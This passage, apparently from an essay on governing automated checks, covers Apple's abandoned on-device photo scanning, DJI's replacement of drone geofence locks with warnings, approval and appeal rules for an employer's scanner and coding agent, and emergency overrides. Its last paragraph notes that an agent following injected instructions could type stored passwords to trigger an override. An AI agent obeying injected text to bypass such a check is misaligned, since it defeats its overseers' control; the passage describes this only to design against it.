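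In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson and 13 other security researchers argued that scanning on the user's device was dangerous regardless of what it initially searched for. Once the mechanism was on every phone, only policy would limit what it searched for, and governments can press for changes to that policy. They also argued that people could alter illegal images to avoid a match, or make innocent ones that matched.

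The two-jurisdiction rule partly addresses this because, as with an update that requires two signatures, one corrupt organisation could not add a picture alone. The rule is much weaker against two governments that cooperate, or against a law that orders Apple to drop it. Human reviewers could still reject a match to a picture of a protest banner, provided that Apple remained free to do so. Supporters of the plan could fairly reply that scanning photos on a server gives the company access to far more, and that abused children also have a claim to privacy.

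Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Virus scanners have run on users' devices for decades, so Apple's decision doesn't prove that every check there is unacceptable. Those scanners serve the owner, who can usually switch them off and sees the results. Apple's check would have reported on the owner to someone else, using a list the owner could not inspect.

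An employer's scanner on a developer's laptop can have the same problem. A list of hashes meant to catch leaked customer records could also include the hash of a union leaflet. The employer can make this less likely by requiring two departments to approve each entry and letting an employee representative inspect the list. The representative only needs to see each entry's source and purpose, so customer records can stay confidential.

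### DJI and the end of the locked zones

By contrast, the Chinese drone maker DJI gave up its power to block flights. For years, its *geofencing* software compared a drone's position with a map and blocked it from taking off in or entering certain areas, such as those around major airports. DJI had introduced this voluntarily. A pilot with permission to fly in a locked zone had to get the drone unlocked first, which for some zones required DJI's approval.

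In January 2025, DJI replaced most of these locks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It also replaced its own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The company had already made a similar change in Europe. It argued that pilots bear final responsibility for their flights, and that authorities now had other means of enforcement, including Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position.

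Using the FAA's data is easy to defend, because a public authority decides where people may fly and DJI's map did not always match its rules. Legitimate pilots also no longer need a manufacturer's permission. But a warning stops only pilots who heed it. DJI replaced a check that blocked flights with review afterward, when Remote ID may help the police find a careless pilot whose drone has hit something. This may be reasonable for a small drone over an empty field, but near a runway the lock could prevent harm that a later fine can't undo.

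The change also shows that a safety measure can disappear when it depends on one company's goodwill. If a city relies on a robot maker's map to keep robots out of a hospital entrance, the permit should require the map and its enforcement, and the company should have to give notice before changing either. A warning would not be a sensible replacement for the lock on a robot that drives itself, since there may be nobody present to read it.

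### What to write down

The parties should agree on these matters in writing before the system goes into use. The table shows how an employer might do this for the coding agent.

| Item | Who may change it | Who must approve | How the change is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on what to block | The security team | A second member, and for any loosening a manager outside the project | A notice to all developers, a week ahead unless urgent |
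| List of approved packages | The security engineer on duty | A second engineer for additions; nobody for urgent removals | A signed list with the reason for each change |
| Checking program | Its supplier | The security team, after testing | A version number and a summary of what behaves differently |
| Access to the evidence | The privacy officer | An employee representative | A page naming the roles that can read it |
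| Consequences for a developer | The developer's manager | The personnel department | A written policy, and a private notice to the person concerned |

The signed and versioned updates described earlier can enforce some of these approvals, for example by rejecting a list that only one engineer has signed.

Each type of verdict also needs a route of appeal. Suppose the server blocks a package that a developer needs. The message should show the rule and the version of the list, with a button that sends the record to a person who didn't write the rule. That person should answer within a fixed time, such as four hours, while the block stays in place. If the block was wrong, the security team should lift it, fix the rule or list, and look for others who received the same verdict.

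Appeals need evidence, so records must be kept at least until the appeal period ends. If the content stays with the customer or the user, they should be able to submit only the relevant part. Appeals also help measure false alarms, but they undercount them because many people will work around a wrong verdict instead of contesting it.

Wrong approvals are harder to appeal because the person harmed may have no connection with the system. A pedestrian knocked over by the delivery robot has no account with the company and has never seen its logs. The robot should therefore carry an identification number and a telephone number, and the company should have to preserve the record of the incident as soon as someone reports it. If the company rejects the complaint, the pedestrian should be able to take it to the city or a regulator.

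Emergency overrides need the most precise wording. The document should state who may override which checks, how long the override lasts and who must review it afterwards. More people should be able to stop the system than to release it. For example, any bystander may press a button that halts a robot on the pavement, but only trained staff or the emergency services should be able to move one that has halted in a road.

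Suppose the ship is flooding and the only working pump has reached the assistant's pressure limit. The chief engineer may reasonably decide to risk the pump and can't ask the office first, so the override has to work without a connection. It should apply only to that pump, expire after perhaps an hour unless the engineer renews it, and leave a record for the office to read when the ship is in port. An alarm on the bridge is a better safeguard against a rash decision than requiring another officer's approval, because that officer may be busy dealing with the flooding.

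The local system must not be able to trigger the override itself. On the ship, the override should be a physical key or switch rather than a command the assistant could send. On the laptop, it should require approval from a second device, since an agent following injected instructions could type any password stored on the laptop.
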